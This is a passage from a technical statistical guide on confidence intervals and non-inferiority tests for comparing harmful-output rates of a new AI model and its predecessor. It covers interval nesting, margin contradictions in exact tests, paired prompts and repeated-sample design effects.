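Wald intervals at different confidence levels are nested because their limits are d̂ ± z·SE, and raising the confidence level only increases z. The Agresti–Caffo and Hauck–Anderson intervals are nested too, because the constants they add do not depend on the confidence level.

Newcombe's intervals are nested even though they don't come from inverting a test of the rate difference. They are built from the Wilson interval for each rate, which does come from inverting a test and is nested. The distances u_new − p̂_new and p̂_old − l_old therefore never shrink as confidence rises. The upper limit increases with both distances, so it cannot fall. Likewise, the lower limit cannot rise, because it decreases as the other two distances, p̂_new − l_new and u_old − p̂_old, grow.

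The table gives the intervals for the catheter trial, in percentage points.

| Method | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | −2.9 to 4.0 | −3.6 to 4.7 | −4.8 to 5.9 |
| Newcombe | −3.1 to 4.3 | −3.9 to 5.1 | −5.6 to 6.8 |
| Score (Mee) | −3.1 to 4.3 | −3.9 to 5.1 | −5.6 to 6.9 |

Since Newcombe's intervals are nested, we can also get a p-value from them. The upper limit equals the 5-point margin when z is about 1.934, which corresponds to a one-sided p-value of 0.027. The score test gives the same p-value to three decimal places.

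**Skewness corrections.** *A New Exact Confidence Interval for the Difference of Two Binomial Proportions* (2019) lists two intervals based on an Edgeworth expansion, a way of adjusting the normal curve for features such as skewness. A standard correction of this kind replaces the score statistic S with the value Z that solves

Z + (g/6)(Z² − 1) = S

where g is the skewness of S at the hypothesised difference. The confidence level does not appear in the equation, so each d has one corrected Z and one p-value. The intervals are nested wherever the equation has a solution.

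A shortcut is to leave S unchanged and compare it with the adjusted cut-off z + (g/6)(z² − 1). The correction now depends on the confidence level, so the intervals are nested only if the cut-off rises with z. If g is negative, as it usually is at the upper limit when harmful outputs are rare, the cut-off rises only while z|g| < 3. When nearly all the uncertainty comes from the new model, |g| is about 1/√λ, where λ is the number of harmful responses expected from that model under the hypothesis. At 95% confidence, the condition then holds if λ is above about 0.43, so it fails only in extreme cases.

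**BCa bootstrap intervals.** A bootstrap draws many new samples from the observed responses, with replacement, and recalculates the difference each time. The simplest 95% interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the recalculated differences. The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) version moves these percentiles to allow for bias and skewness. *On the Comparison between the Reliability of Units* (2022) gives the formula for the adjusted percentile:

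Φ( z₀ + (z₀ + z)/(1 − a(z₀ + z)) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and z is the normal quantile for the unadjusted percentile. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) explains that the bias constant z₀ depends on the share of resampled differences at or below the observed one. The acceleration constant a is computed by leaving out one observation at a time and measuring the effect.

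With w = z₀ + z, the fraction is w/(1 − aw). Its slope is 1/(1 − aw)², which is positive, so a higher confidence level moves both percentiles outwards. Nesting can fail if w crosses 1/a, where the fraction jumps from plus infinity to minus infinity. But the usual formula for a is a sum of cubes divided by six times the 3/2 power of the sum of squares, so |a| is at most 1/6. The jump therefore cannot occur while w is between −6 and 6, which covers ordinary confidence levels unless z₀ is very large.

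BCa intervals are nested in practice if the analyst uses the same resamples at every level. With fresh resamples for each level, a 95% limit can fall inside the 94% interval by chance. If neither model gives a harmful response, all the resampled differences are zero, and the bias-correction and acceleration constants are undefined.

### How nesting fails

Nesting can fail when the p-value of a difference depends on the confidence level. This happens with a method in Wang's *On construction of the smallest one-sided confidence interval* (2010), which aims to make exact one-sided intervals as short as possible. For any fixed ranking of the possible results, Wang shows how to construct the smallest exact interval consistent with that ranking, and proves that inverting a test based on the ranking gives the same interval. Intervals built from a fixed ranking are nested.

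Wang's intervals at different confidence levels can fail to be nested because of how the method ranks the possible results. To find an upper limit for d, it starts with the result most favourable to the new model, in which the new model's outputs are never harmful and its predecessor's always are. It then repeatedly adds the neighbouring result that would have the lowest upper limit at the required confidence level. The result with the lowest upper limit at 95% may not have the lowest at 96%, so the two levels can produce different rankings.

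Fay and Hunsberger give an example with 2 events out of 7 in one group and 2 out of 5 in the other. For the second rate minus the first, they report one-sided lower limits of −0.467 at 95% and −0.442 at 96%. The 96% interval is therefore shorter than the 95% interval, when it should be longer. If the group of seven is the new model and the group of five is its predecessor, the limits become upper limits for d of 46.7 and 44.2 percentage points. With a margin of 45 points, the new model would pass at the 4% level but fail at the more lenient 5% level.

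Kabaila and Lloyd (2004) had already identified the cause in *Buehler confidence limits and nesting*. They found that the tightest possible limits for a given ranking may not be nested if the ranking depends on α. Lloyd and Kabaila (2010), responding to Wang's paper in *Letter to the Editor*, explain that such a ranking is used for efficiency. Ranking results by an estimate of the difference usually gives limits that are less efficient in large samples. Ranking them by an approximate limit at the required level restores the efficiency but sacrifices nesting.

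Non-nested intervals may be uncommon at the confidence levels people report. Shan and Wang (2013), in *ExactCIdiff*, accept that the intervals are not nested in theory, but report that they were nested at 90%, 95% and 99% in a numerical study. Those levels are much further apart than 95% and 96%, so a change in ranking could more easily go unnoticed.

Any method that optimises separately at each confidence level can produce intervals that are not nested. Thulin and Zwanzig found this problem in Crow's intervals for a single proportion, which minimise length one level at a time. The test by Baas and colleagues selects the passing results that maximise average power. It could have the same problem unless every result that passes at a strict level is also required to pass at looser ones.

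Software can break nesting even when the p-value does not depend on the confidence level. A program usually finds a limit by searching for a value where the p-value equals the cut-off. In the Fisher–Irwin example, this happens at 0.993, 1.006 and 1.014 near the upper end, and only the outermost is the correct limit for the filled interval. A solver might return 1.014 at 95% confidence but a value just below 1 at 95.002%.

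Bisection, which repeatedly halves the range being searched, avoids this if it starts from the same two values at every level. At the first midpoint where the searches for two levels diverge, the one for the higher confidence level moves outwards, so its limit cannot end up further in. A solver that starts from a different guess at each level doesn't guarantee this. Searching inwards from the far end in small steps is safer. Wang illustrates this for a lower limit, starting at −1 and moving up by 0.001 at a time. The precaution matters for any statistic that isn't monotone. According to Martín Andrés and Herranz Tejedor, the statistic behind Hawila and Berg's exact-corrected interval is one of these.

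Finally, an analyst can break nesting by using different methods at different confidence levels. In the catheter trial, the upper limit is 5.10 points for the 95% score interval and 4.85 points for the 96% Wald interval. Each method produces nested intervals on its own, but a report that combined these two would show the upper limit falling as the confidence level rose.

### Nesting is not coverage

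Intervals can be nested and still all be too short. The Wald method has all four properties, but Shan and Wang point out that its worst-case coverage is zero at any sample size and confidence level.

This happens because the interval has zero width when neither model gives a harmful response. If the predecessor is never harmful and the new model has a harmful-output rate of 0.01%, about 90% of evaluations with 1,000 prompts per model will have no harmful responses. In those evaluations the interval misses the true difference at every confidence level, so its coverage is at most 10%. Coverage approaches zero as the new model's rate gets closer to zero.

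Wang's intervals, by contrast, are not always nested, but each has at least its stated coverage. A developer who chooses one confidence level before seeing the data therefore keeps the full coverage guarantee.

A developer might calculate the one-sided 95% and 96% upper limits and report the lower one. The 95% limit can be too low in up to 5% of evaluations and the 96% limit in up to 4%, so the reported limit could be too low in as many as 9% if the intervals are not nested. With nested intervals, the 95% limit is never above the 96% limit, so the reported limit is too low in at most 5%.

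## Why exact tests can contradict themselves across margins, and a disputed repair

The intervals from Chan's exact test are nested across confidence levels, but the test can still contradict itself when the margin changes. Fay and Hunsberger show this with data that the statistician Joachim Röhmel made up for the purpose. A new treatment fails in 76 of 170 patients (44.7%) and the old one in 130 of 248 (52.4%), so the observed difference is −7.7 percentage points. With a margin of 2.5 points, Chan's test gives a p-value of 0.0226. A looser margin of 2.6 points should be easier to meet, but the p-value rises to 0.0240.

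Both results are significant at the usual 2.5% level. But at a level of 2.3%, we would conclude that the new treatment is less than 2.5 points worse but not that it is less than 2.6 points worse, even though the first conclusion implies the second. The ordinary score test doesn't produce this contradiction on the same data, since its p-value falls from about 0.0201 to 0.0191 as the margin widens.

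Röhmel (2005), in *Problems with Existing Procedures to Calculate Exact Unconditional P‐Values for Non‐Inferiority/Superiority*, reported that the commercial package StatXact adopted the new exact methods soon after their publication, although some of the proofs had gaps. Röhmel warned that the test and the confidence interval could easily lead to different conclusions.

### A ranking that changes with the margin

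Chan's p-value is a sum over results selected by their rank on the score statistic. The formula for that statistic contains the margin M, so changing M can reverse the order of two results.

Suppose each model answers 100 prompts. The table compares two possible results. In the first, neither model gives a harmful response. In the second, the new model gives 3 harmful responses and its predecessor gives 5. A higher score is more favourable to the new model.

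| Margin | Score with 0 and 0 harmful | Score with 3 and 5 harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.01 | 1.06 |
| 3 points | 1.76 | 1.67 |

With the 1-point margin, the result with 3 harmful responses from the new model and 5 from its predecessor ranks higher because the new model did better. With the 3-point margin, the result with no harmful responses ranks higher because a new model with a harmful-output rate of 3% or more would be unlikely to give 100 harmless responses in a row.

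Suppose the developer observes 3 and 5. Chan's test excludes the result with no harmful responses from the sum at the 1-point margin but includes it at the 3-point margin. Each result added to the sum raises the p-value. Usually the p-value still falls as the margin widens, because the results already in the sum become less likely under the null hypothesis. In Röhmel's example, the change in ranking raised the p-value by more than this effect lowered it.

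An exact test that ranks the possible results the same way at every margin cannot contradict itself across margins. Its p-value is the largest probability of a fixed set of results over all pairs of true rates with d at or above M. Loosening the margin only removes pairs, so the p-value cannot rise. Ranking by the observed difference has this advantage, as Fay and Hunsberger point out for a version that breaks ties with Wald statistics.

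The usual reason for ranking by the score statistic is power. Fay and Hunsberger accept that several simulation studies found score-based tests more powerful than tests based on simple Wald-type statistics, but they think the reason is unclear. The gain may come only from the score statistic having fewer ties.

### Chan and Zhang's cure

The Chan–Zhang interval removes the contradiction by filling any gaps among the differences that the exact test does not reject. Hawila and Berg give the p-value that matches its upper limit. In the sign used here, it is

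p_CZ(M) = max over all d ≥ M of p_exact(d)

where p_exact(d) is Chan's p-value when the margin is d. Instead of relying on the p-value at the margin alone, the analyst takes the largest p-value for any difference at least that bad. Widening the margin removes candidates from this search, so p_CZ can never rise. In Röhmel's example, p_CZ at 2.5 points is at least 0.0240, because the search includes 2.6 points.

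The calculation is slow because each difference needs its own search over the predecessor's unknown rate. It also can't stop at the first difference the test rejects because, as Lakkis and Lakkis point out, the differences a test does not reject may form separate intervals. Their own exact likelihood score test has the same problem.

The Chan–Zhang interval also has less power than Chan's test. Since p_CZ is never smaller than Chan's p-value, every result that passes with the interval also passes Chan's test, but some results pass only Chan's test. Hawila and Berg regard this as a defect, arguing that Chan's test already keeps the type I error below the stated level.

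They give three examples in which the two methods disagree. Here they are in terms of failures:

| Failures, new and old | Margin | One-sided level | Chan's p-value | Chan–Zhang p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 8, 9 of 19 | 10 points | 25% | 0.200 | 0.370 |
| 1 of 6, 4 of 6 | 12 points | 2.5% | 0.023 | 0.030 |
| 11 of 18, 20 of 25 | 10 points | 2.5% | 0.024 | 0.027 |

The paper is inconsistent about the example with the largest gap. Its table of results has eight patients on the new treatment, but a figure that supposedly shows the same data has nine. The table's other numbers fit eight. With 5 successes out of 8, the Wald p-value is 0.167, as published, whereas 5 out of 9 would give 0.26. The table also gives the Wald method a maximum error rate of 43.0%, which equals 0.9⁸, the probability that the treatment succeeds in all eight patients when its failure rate is 10%.

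An example with eight patients on the new treatment shows why the Chan–Zhang p-value is so high. At a margin of 10 points, the observed result scores 0.947, slightly higher than the 0.943 for a result with no failures in either group, so Chan's test leaves the no-failure result out of the sum. At about 11.7 points, the no-failure result scores higher than the observed one, so the test includes it. If the old treatment never fails and the new one fails 11.7% of the time, the no-failure result alone has a probability of 0.883⁸, or 37.0%, which matches the published Chan–Zhang p-value of 0.370.

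Such a jump could easily occur in a safety evaluation, where one of the most likely results may be that neither model gives a harmful response. But the example uses a one-sided level of 25%, which corresponds to a 50% confidence interval, and no regulator would accept that.

The example with six patients per group seems to be a numerical error. The observed result is 1 failure on the new treatment and 4 on the old. Its mirror image, which swaps the groups and swaps failures with successes, is 2 failures on the new treatment and 5 on the old. When the groups are the same size, these two results have exactly the same score at every margin, so Chan's test must count both. With true failure rates of 56% and 44%, the probabilities of the counted results sum to 0.0304. Leaving out the mirror image reduces the largest sum to about 0.0227, which agrees with the published 0.023. The software probably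 treated the two equal scores as different because of rounding.

With the tie handled correctly, Chan's p-value is 0.030, the same as the Chan–Zhang p-value, and the new treatment fails by both methods. The same correction means that the maximum error rate for Chan's test in this design should be about 1.2%, not the 2.2% that Hawila and Berg report. They also give 1.2% for the Chan–Zhang interval, so in this example the interval is no more conservative than Chan's test.

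The example with groups of 18 and 25 has no such mirror-image ties and remains a plausible case of lost power at an ordinary significance level. Hawila and Berg calculated power curves for two very small designs. With groups of 5 and 11 patients, a margin of 3 points and a one-sided level of 35%, 4 of the 72 possible results passed Chan's test but not the Chan–Zhang version. With groups of 12 and 5 patients, a margin of 33 points and a level of 5%, 1 of the 78 possible results did, but that result was likely enough to affect power visibly. Hawila and Berg say that the differences between methods are usually not dramatic.

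### The exact-corrected interval

Hawila and Berg wanted an interval that always agrees with Chan's test at the planned margin without the Chan–Zhang method's loss of power. They start from the score statistic for a hypothesised difference d,

Z(d) = (d − d̂)/SE(d)

where SE(d) is the score test's standard error at d. They then subtract a correction:

Z_EC(d) = Z(d) − [SE(M)/SE(d)] · [Z(M) − z_exact]

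Here z_exact is the standard normal value whose upper-tail area equals Chan's p-value at M. When d = M, the ratio of standard errors is 1 and the two Z(M) terms cancel, leaving only z_exact. The corrected statistic therefore gives exactly Chan's p-value at that one point.

Martín Andrés and Herranz Tejedor rewrite the formula in a way that makes it easier to understand:

Z_EC(d) = (d − d*)/SE(d), with d* = M − SE(M) · z_exact

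The correction replaces the observed difference d̂ with d*, the difference at which the ordinary score formula would give Chan's p-value at M. In Röhmel's example with a margin of 2.5 points, SE(M) is 4.98 points and z_exact is 2.003, so d* is about −7.47 points, while the observed difference is −7.71. This moves the whole interval up by about a quarter of a point. In the catheter trial, the correction raises the upper 95% limit from 5.10 to about 5.2 points.

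Hawila and Berg prove that the upper limit is below M exactly when Chan's test rejects M, provided that Z_EC only rises as d increases. A developer who uses the interval for a single decision at the planned margin therefore has the same type I error control as with Chan's test. The interval takes seconds to compute because it requires only one exact p-value.

One of Hawila and Berg's numbers seems to conflict with this theorem. In a small flu vaccine trial, 7 of 15 vaccinated people and 12 of 15 people on placebo became ill. Hawila and Berg report a p-value of 0.008 from Chan's test of whether the vaccine worked at all, but an exact-corrected 95% interval that includes zero. The p-value must be wrong, because if both true rates were 50%, results at least as favourable as the observed one would have a total probability of 0.028, and Chan's p-value cannot be lower than that.

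Unusually, the interval changes with the planned margin even when the data stay the same. The table shows how it changes in Röhmel's example.

| Planned margin | Chan's p-value | Adjusted difference d* | Upper 95% limit | Upper 95.4% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 points | 0.0226 | −7.47 | 2.29 | 2.46 |
| 2.6 points | 0.0240 | −7.24 | 2.51 | 2.69 |

A 95.4% interval corresponds to the one-sided level of 2.3%. An analyst who planned a margin of 2.5 points gets a limit of 2.46 and can declare non-inferiority. If the analyst had planned a looser margin of 2.6 points, the same patients would give a limit of 2.69, which is too high to declare non-inferiority.

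The correction matters less in large samples. Hawila and Berg simulated trials with 10 to 640 patients per group, using 10,000 data sets for each combination of settings, and the average correction to the statistic approached zero as the groups grew. But the true success rates were 30%, 50% or 70%, so the simulations provide little evidence about a model whose harmful-output rate is 0.05%, for which even a large evaluation may produce very few harmful responses.

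### The objections of 2024

Martín Andrés and Herranz Tejedor criticised the method in a 2024 comment. Hawila and Berg do not appear to have published a reply.

They object to the word "exact" in the paper's title. The interval uses an exact test only at the planned margin. At every other difference it relies on a normal approximation, so a 95% interval isn't guaranteed to contain the true difference at least 95% of the time. The objection is correct, and it matters to anyone who reads the interval as a general statement about how much worse the new model could be.

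For the same reason, they think it makes no sense to compare the method with the Chan–Zhang interval, since an exact interval has to respect the stated error rate and an approximate one does not. That goes too far, because both methods respect the error rate at the planned margin, and Hawila and Berg can reasonably compare how often each declares non-inferiority there. Comparing the rest of the two intervals would be unfair to Chan and Zhang.

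Martín Andrés and Herranz Tejedor also consider the evidence for the method thin. Statisticians have studied approximate intervals for the risk difference thoroughly, and they expected a comparison with the better ones over a wide range of realistic settings. Instead, the paper gives a few examples, including a power curve with a two-sided error of 70%. The apparent mistake in the example with six patients per group strengthens this objection. A minor complaint is that the paper reverses the sign of the difference partway through.

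A more serious objection is that the exact-corrected interval brings back the contradiction that the Chan–Zhang interval exists to avoid. Chan's test can reject the null hypothesis at a strict margin but not at a looser one, and the exact-corrected interval returns to Chan's p-value at M. The limits of 2.46 and 2.69 points in Röhmel's example confirm the problem.

The two sides also disagree about whether a confidence interval should depend on the planned margin. Martín Andrés and Herranz Tejedor point to the interval for the mean of a normal distribution, which is the same whatever value the researcher planned to test. Hawila and Berg agree that people would naturally expect this, but argue that an interval consistent with Chan's p-value has to depend on the margin. Their critics reply that inverting Chan's test means testing every possible difference, so the resulting interval doesn't depend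 on the planned margin.

Both arguments are right, but about different intervals. Inverting Chan's test gives the Chan–Zhang interval, which does not depend on the planned margin. But no such interval can agree with Chan's test at every margin. At the 2.3% level in Röhmel's example, it would have to exclude 2.5 points and include 2.6, but any upper limit that excludes 2.5 also excludes 2.6. The analyst has to give up either a fixed interval or full agreement with the test. Hawila and Berg let the interval change with the planned margin, while Chan and Zhang accept some disagreement with the test and lose some power as a result.

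### Inside the 90% interval but outside the 95% one

In their comment, Martín Andrés and Herranz Tejedor claim that a difference might lie inside the exact-corrected 90% interval but outside the 95% interval from the same data. They give no worked example of this, but they do give one in which Z_EC falls and then rises as d increases. That example violates the assumption behind Hawila and Berg's theorem, and we can use it to test the claim.

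In terms of harmful outputs, each model answers six prompts. The predecessor gives six harmful responses, the new model gives none, and the margin is 5 points. This is the most favourable result possible for the new model, so Chan's p-value is just its own probability, maximised over the predecessor's rate:

max over p_old of p_old⁶ · (0.95 − p_old)⁶ = 0.475¹² ≈ 0.00013

The score test gives a slightly larger p-value, so the correction moves the difference in the new model's favour. The observed difference is already −100 points, so the adjusted difference d* is about −100.19 points, which is impossible.

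Let e be the distance of d from −1, so that d = −1 + e. The constrained estimates are then e/2 for the new model and 1 − e/2 for its predecessor. Substituting them into the formula gives

Z_EC = (0.0019 + e) / √( e(1 − e/2)/6 )

As e approaches zero, so does the denominator, but the numerator does not, so the statistic grows without bound. Martín Andrés and Herranz Tejedor report values of 0.2242 at a difference of −0.9990, 0.2133 at −0.9981 and 0.2921 at −0.9900. With the more precise shift of 0.00189, the formula reproduces all three to within 0.0002. The minimum is at about −0.9981, and from there the statistic rises steadily.

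Each cut-off therefore has two solutions:

| Confidence level | Cut-off | Solution near −1 | Other solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.645 | −0.999992 | −0.635 |
| 95% | 1.96 | −0.999994 | −0.518 |

The test does not reject risk differences that lie between the two solutions. This range at 95% confidence must contain the 90% range, because the value of Z_EC at each difference does not depend on the confidence level. The test in the opposite direction never rejects, because the statistic is always positive. Once we fill the tiny gap near −1, the nested intervals therefore run from −1 to −0.635 at 90% confidence and from −1 to −0.518 at 95%.

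Nesting fails if software returns the wrong solution. Suppose it correctly finds an upper limit of −0.635 at 90% confidence but stops at −0.999994 at 95%. A difference of −0.8 is then inside the 90% interval and outside the 95% one, as the critics warned. Choosing the solution near −1 at both levels doesn't help, because the 95% interval would still end slightly below the 90% one.

If the analyst uses the same planned margin at both confidence levels, the claim is therefore true only when the intervals are calculated carelessly. If the margin changes, nesting can fail even when the software is correct. In Röhmel's example, the 95% interval with a planned margin of 2.5 points ends at 2.29 points, but the 94.7% interval with a planned margin of 2.6 points ends at about 2.39.

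The double solution is unlikely to affect an AI developer. It arises here because the predecessor gave a harmful response to every prompt and the new model gave none, and Martín Andrés and Herranz Tejedor accept that the statistic is almost always monotone. The contradiction across margins is more worrying because it occurs in Röhmel's example, which has hundreds of patients and ordinary failure rates.

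### Fixing the margin in advance

The usual reason for fixing a margin in advance is to stop a developer from loosening it after a disappointing result. With Chan's test, the developer may also have a reason to tighten it. If Röhmel's data came from two models and were tested at the 2.3% level, a developer who had planned a margin of 2.6 points would fail but could pass by switching to 2.5. A reader might take the change as a sign of rigour. A plan that commits only to a margin of "no more than 3 points" would allow this switch, so the developer should register one exact number.

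The Chan–Zhang interval protects readers even when a developer looks at the data and then announces the smallest margin that passes. The announcement is false if the true difference is at or above that margin. Under this interval, a margin passes only if Chan's test rejects every difference at or above it, so a false announcement requires the test to have rejected the true difference. At the 2.5% level, this happens at most 2.5% of the time. Neither Chan's test alone nor the exact-corrected interval offers this guarantee when the developer chooses the margin after seeing the data.

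This is a good reason to accept the loss of power when a developer publishes an interval for other people to use. A customer who runs a children's service may tolerate a much smaller rise in harmful outputs than the developer did, and can compare the Chan–Zhang limit with their own margin. Making that comparison with an exact-corrected interval would be a mistake, because its limit depends on the developer's planned margin.

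Chan's test is enough for a single release decision at a registered margin, and a model sometimes passes it when it would fail by the Chan–Zhang interval. The developer can base the decision on the test's p-value and publish the interval beside it. Since the two may disagree, the plan should state which one determines the decision, and specify the software and its settings. Röhmel found that StatXact's version of the Berger–Boos adjustment for non-zero margins could give controversial results when group sizes were very different, as they would be if a developer compared a few hundred new responses with thousands from the predecessor.

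## Shared prompts, repeated samples and grading errors

The intervals described so far assume that each model answers its own sample of prompts, that all responses are independent, and that the grader is always right. In practice, both models usually answer the same prompts, sometimes several times each, and graders make mistakes. Accounting for shared prompts usually makes non-inferiority easier to show, while ignoring repeated samples or grading errors can let a worse model pass the test.

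### The paired table

When two models answer the same prompts, their harmful-output counts tend to rise and fall together. A paired analysis uses this correlation by comparing the models prompt by prompt. Some medical studies are paired in a similar way, with each patient receiving both treatments. Hengelbrock, Konietschke and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values*, describe a study in which each stroke patient had one ward round by video and one in person on the same day, to test whether the remote assessments were non-inferior to the in-person ones.

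Suppose two models answer the same 500 prompts, with these results:

| | Old model harmful | Old model harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model harmful | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| New model harmless | 10 | 460 | 470 |
| Total | 25 | 475 | 500 |

The harmful-output rates are 6% and 5%, so the observed difference is +1 point. The 15 prompts on which both models were harmful add the same amount to both rates and cancel out. Only the prompts on which the models disagree affect the difference. If b is the number on which only the new model was harmful and c the number on which only the old one was, then

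d̂ = (b − c)/n

SE = √( [(b + c)/n − d̂²]/n )

The standard error is 1.00 point here, whereas the formula for independent samples gives 1.44. The gap comes from the covariance, which measures how far the two outcomes move together. Zhang and colleagues give the general rule:

Var(new − old) = Var(new) + Var(old) − 2·Cov(new, old)

For a single prompt, the two variances add up to 0.1039. The covariance is the share of prompts on which both models were harmful minus the product of the two rates, or 0.03 − 0.06 × 0.05 = 0.027. Subtracting the covariance twice leaves 0.0499, less than half the original variance.

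| Analysis | Upper 90% limit, in points | Upper 95% limit, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Independent samples (Wald) | 3.37 | 3.83 |
| Paired (Wald) | 2.64 | 2.96 |
| Paired (Tango) | 2.76 | 3.14 |

With a margin of 3 percentage points and a one-sided 5% test, which uses the 90% interval, the new model passes only if the analysis is paired. At the stricter 2.5% level, it passes under only one of the two paired methods.

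Ignoring the pairing inflates the standard error and makes the interval wider than it needs to be. This makes a non-inferiority test more cautious, but it makes a test for a significant regression less cautious, because a real regression becomes harder to detect.

The paired table can also show changes that don't appear in the two rates. Qwen1.5-MoE gave harmful responses to 7.6% of plainly worded requests both before and after Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues reduced its active subnetworks. But the responses to 14 requests went from harmless to harmful, and 14 went from harmful to harmless. When the team reran the original model, only 9 labels changed.

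### Tango's interval

Like the unpaired Wald interval, the paired one can have zero width. This happens if the models never disagree, however few prompts they answered. Tango (1998), in *Equivalence test and confidence interval for the difference in proportions*, developed a score interval for paired data that avoids this problem.

As in the unpaired score test, the standard error is calculated as if the true difference were exactly M. With the sign used here, the statistic is

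T(M) = (nM − b + c) / √( n[2q + M(1 − M)] )

A large T is evidence for non-inferiority. The quantity q is the most likely probability that only the old model is harmful on a prompt, given a true difference of M. The corresponding probability for the new model is q + M. *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives the explicit solution:

q = (√(B² − 4AC) − B)/(2A)

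- A = 2n
- B = (2n − b + c)M − b − c
- C = −cM(1 − M)

In the example, with M = 0.03, A is 1,000, B is 4.85 and C is −0.291, so q is 1.48%. Under the null hypothesis, the new model alone would produce harmful output on 4.48% of prompts. The numerator of T is 500 × 0.03 − 15 + 10 = 10 and the denominator is 5.42, so T is 1.85. The p-value is about 0.032, so the new model passes at the 5% level. The upper 90% limit, the difference at which T equals 1.645, is 2.76 points.

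If the models never disagree, the upper limit becomes z²/(n + z²). For 500 prompts and a 90% interval, that is 0.54 points.

Hengelbrock and colleagues explain that this interval is consistent with Nam's non-inferiority test because both use the same score function. With a margin of zero, Nam's test becomes McNemar's test, a standard test of whether b and c differ by more than chance.

An interval of this kind could still have gaps if T sometimes fell as the hypothesised difference rose. Hengelbrock and colleagues define its limits as an infimum and a supremum, a form that covers such cases. The precaution turns out to be unnecessary, because we can prove that T is monotone. Let x be the observed difference, d the hypothesised one, and s = 2q + d the share of prompts on which the models should disagree if d is correct. Differentiating T and substituting the equation for q shows that T does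 not fall as long as

2s² − 5·x·d·s + 2x²d² + x·d − x²(1 − s) ≥ 0

Swapping the two models reverses the signs of x and d but leaves this condition unchanged, so it is enough to check x ≥ 0:

- **d at or above x:** As a quadratic in s, the left side has the discriminant x(d − x)(9xd − x² − 8). This is never positive when x and d are at most 1, so the left side is never negative.
- **d at or below 0:** Here s is at least the observed share of disagreements, and therefore at least x. Using the equation for s to replace one s² leaves −x² as the only negative term, and the remaining s² is at least as large.
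- **d between 0 and x:** The left side increases with s, and s is smallest when c = 0. Direct substitution shows that the left side is not negative even then.

Like the unpaired score test, Tango's method therefore has all four forms of consistency discussed earlier, although its error rate is only approximately right.

Yang (2013), in *A non-iterative implementation of Tango's score confidence interval*, gives a closed-form calculation and notes that score-based intervals have outperformed other asymptotic intervals for paired data. The source file *R/pairbinci.R*, from software that calculates these intervals, also offers a skewness correction to improve one-sided coverage, the kind that matters for non-inferiority.

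### A paired test of harmful outputs

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues used Tango's interval when they tested their repaired models on 889 new requests. A repaired model passed if the upper end of the 90% interval for the paired change was below 3 points.

| Model | Observed rise, in points | Upper limit, in points | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.56 | 1.80 | Yes |
| OLMoE | 0.79 | 2.10 | Yes |
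| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2.59 | 4.37 | No |

The result for Qwen1.5-MoE probably depended on pairing. If its original harmful-output rate on these requests was between 30% and 70%, an interval for independent samples would have extended above 4 points.

The result also depended on the number of requests. On the 472 requests used to develop the repair, OLMoE's observed rise was 1.27 points, with an upper limit of 3.23, so it would have failed the same rule.

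A paired analysis normally needs a label for both responses to each prompt. Hengelbrock and colleagues propose generalised estimating equations, a regression method that also uses prompts with only one labelled response. In their simulations, it gave narrower intervals and more power when data were missing. The method assumes that whether a label is missing does not depend on what the label would have been.

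That assumption is risky in a safety evaluation. When Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues halved the number of active subnetworks in GPT-OSS-20B, the modified model gave no final answer to 162 of 1,416 prompts, compared with 3 for the original. Leaving out those prompts could have biased the comparison, since a model may be more likely to fail to give a final answer on some kinds of request. The team instead graded the whole output when the final-answer marker was missing.

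### Several responses per prompt

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a developer may collect several responses to each prompt. Responses to the same prompt are not independent, because a prompt that draws one harmful response is more likely to draw another.

Let each of n prompts receive m responses from one model, and let ρ be the correlation between two responses to the same prompt. The variance of the observed rate is

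p(1 − p)/(nm) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets, called the design effect, arises because each response is correlated with the m − 1 others to the same prompt. With 500 prompts, 10 responses to each and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 5,000 responses give about as much precision as 909 independent ones. Sampling more responses to the same prompts cannot raise this figure above n/ρ, which is 1,000 here, so exceeding that limit requires new prompts.

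To compare two models, the developer can subtract the old model's share of harmful responses from the new model's on each prompt. The standard error of the average difference is the standard deviation of these differences divided by √n, where n is the number of prompts. This accounts for both the shared prompts and the repeated responses.

The relevant ρ is now the correlation between repeated differences on the same prompt. It may be much lower than the correlation for either model alone, because any difficulty that affects both models equally cancels out. If ρ is 0.2 in the 500-prompt example and the developer collects five responses per prompt from each model, the standard error falls from 1.00 point to 0.60. Treating all the responses as independent would understate it at 0.45, making a false declaration of non-inferiority more likely. If each model always responded the same way to a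 given prompt, ρ would be 1 and the extra responses would not reduce the standard error.

A bootstrap has to preserve the same structure by resampling whole prompts with all their responses. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, expanded 200 harmful requests into a benchmark of 216,486 prompts in 60 languages. To calculate intervals, they resampled the original requests and kept all translations and variants of each together.

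On the translated prompts, Olmo-3.1-32B had a harmful-output rate of 13.7%, with a 95% interval from 12.2% to 15.2%. About 2,000 independent prompts would give an interval of the same width, so the large benchmark contains far less information than its size suggests. On the original English requests, the same model gave no harmful responses, and the bootstrap interval ran from 0% to 0% because resampling cannot produce an outcome that never occurred in the data. An exact 95% interval for 0 out of 200 would extend to about 1.8%.

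Resampling only the responses within each prompt is a more serious mistake, because it captures how much a model's performance varies on the same prompts but not how much the result depends on which prompts the developer chose. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, uses this method for its capability tests and warns that it can understate uncertainty in very small datasets. The understatement is worst when a model nearly always passes or nearly always fails and there are few attempts.

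A model's outputs on unrelated prompts can also be correlated if they share a random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. In one experiment, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues used the same seed for every request in a run. Across three seeds, the original Qwen1.5-MoE had harmful-output rates of 53.8%, 49.6% and 39.0%, a wider spread than independent sampling would produce. The effect of removing a subnetwork varied much less (17.2, 16.5 and 17.6 percentage points) because both versions of the model used the same seed in each comparison.

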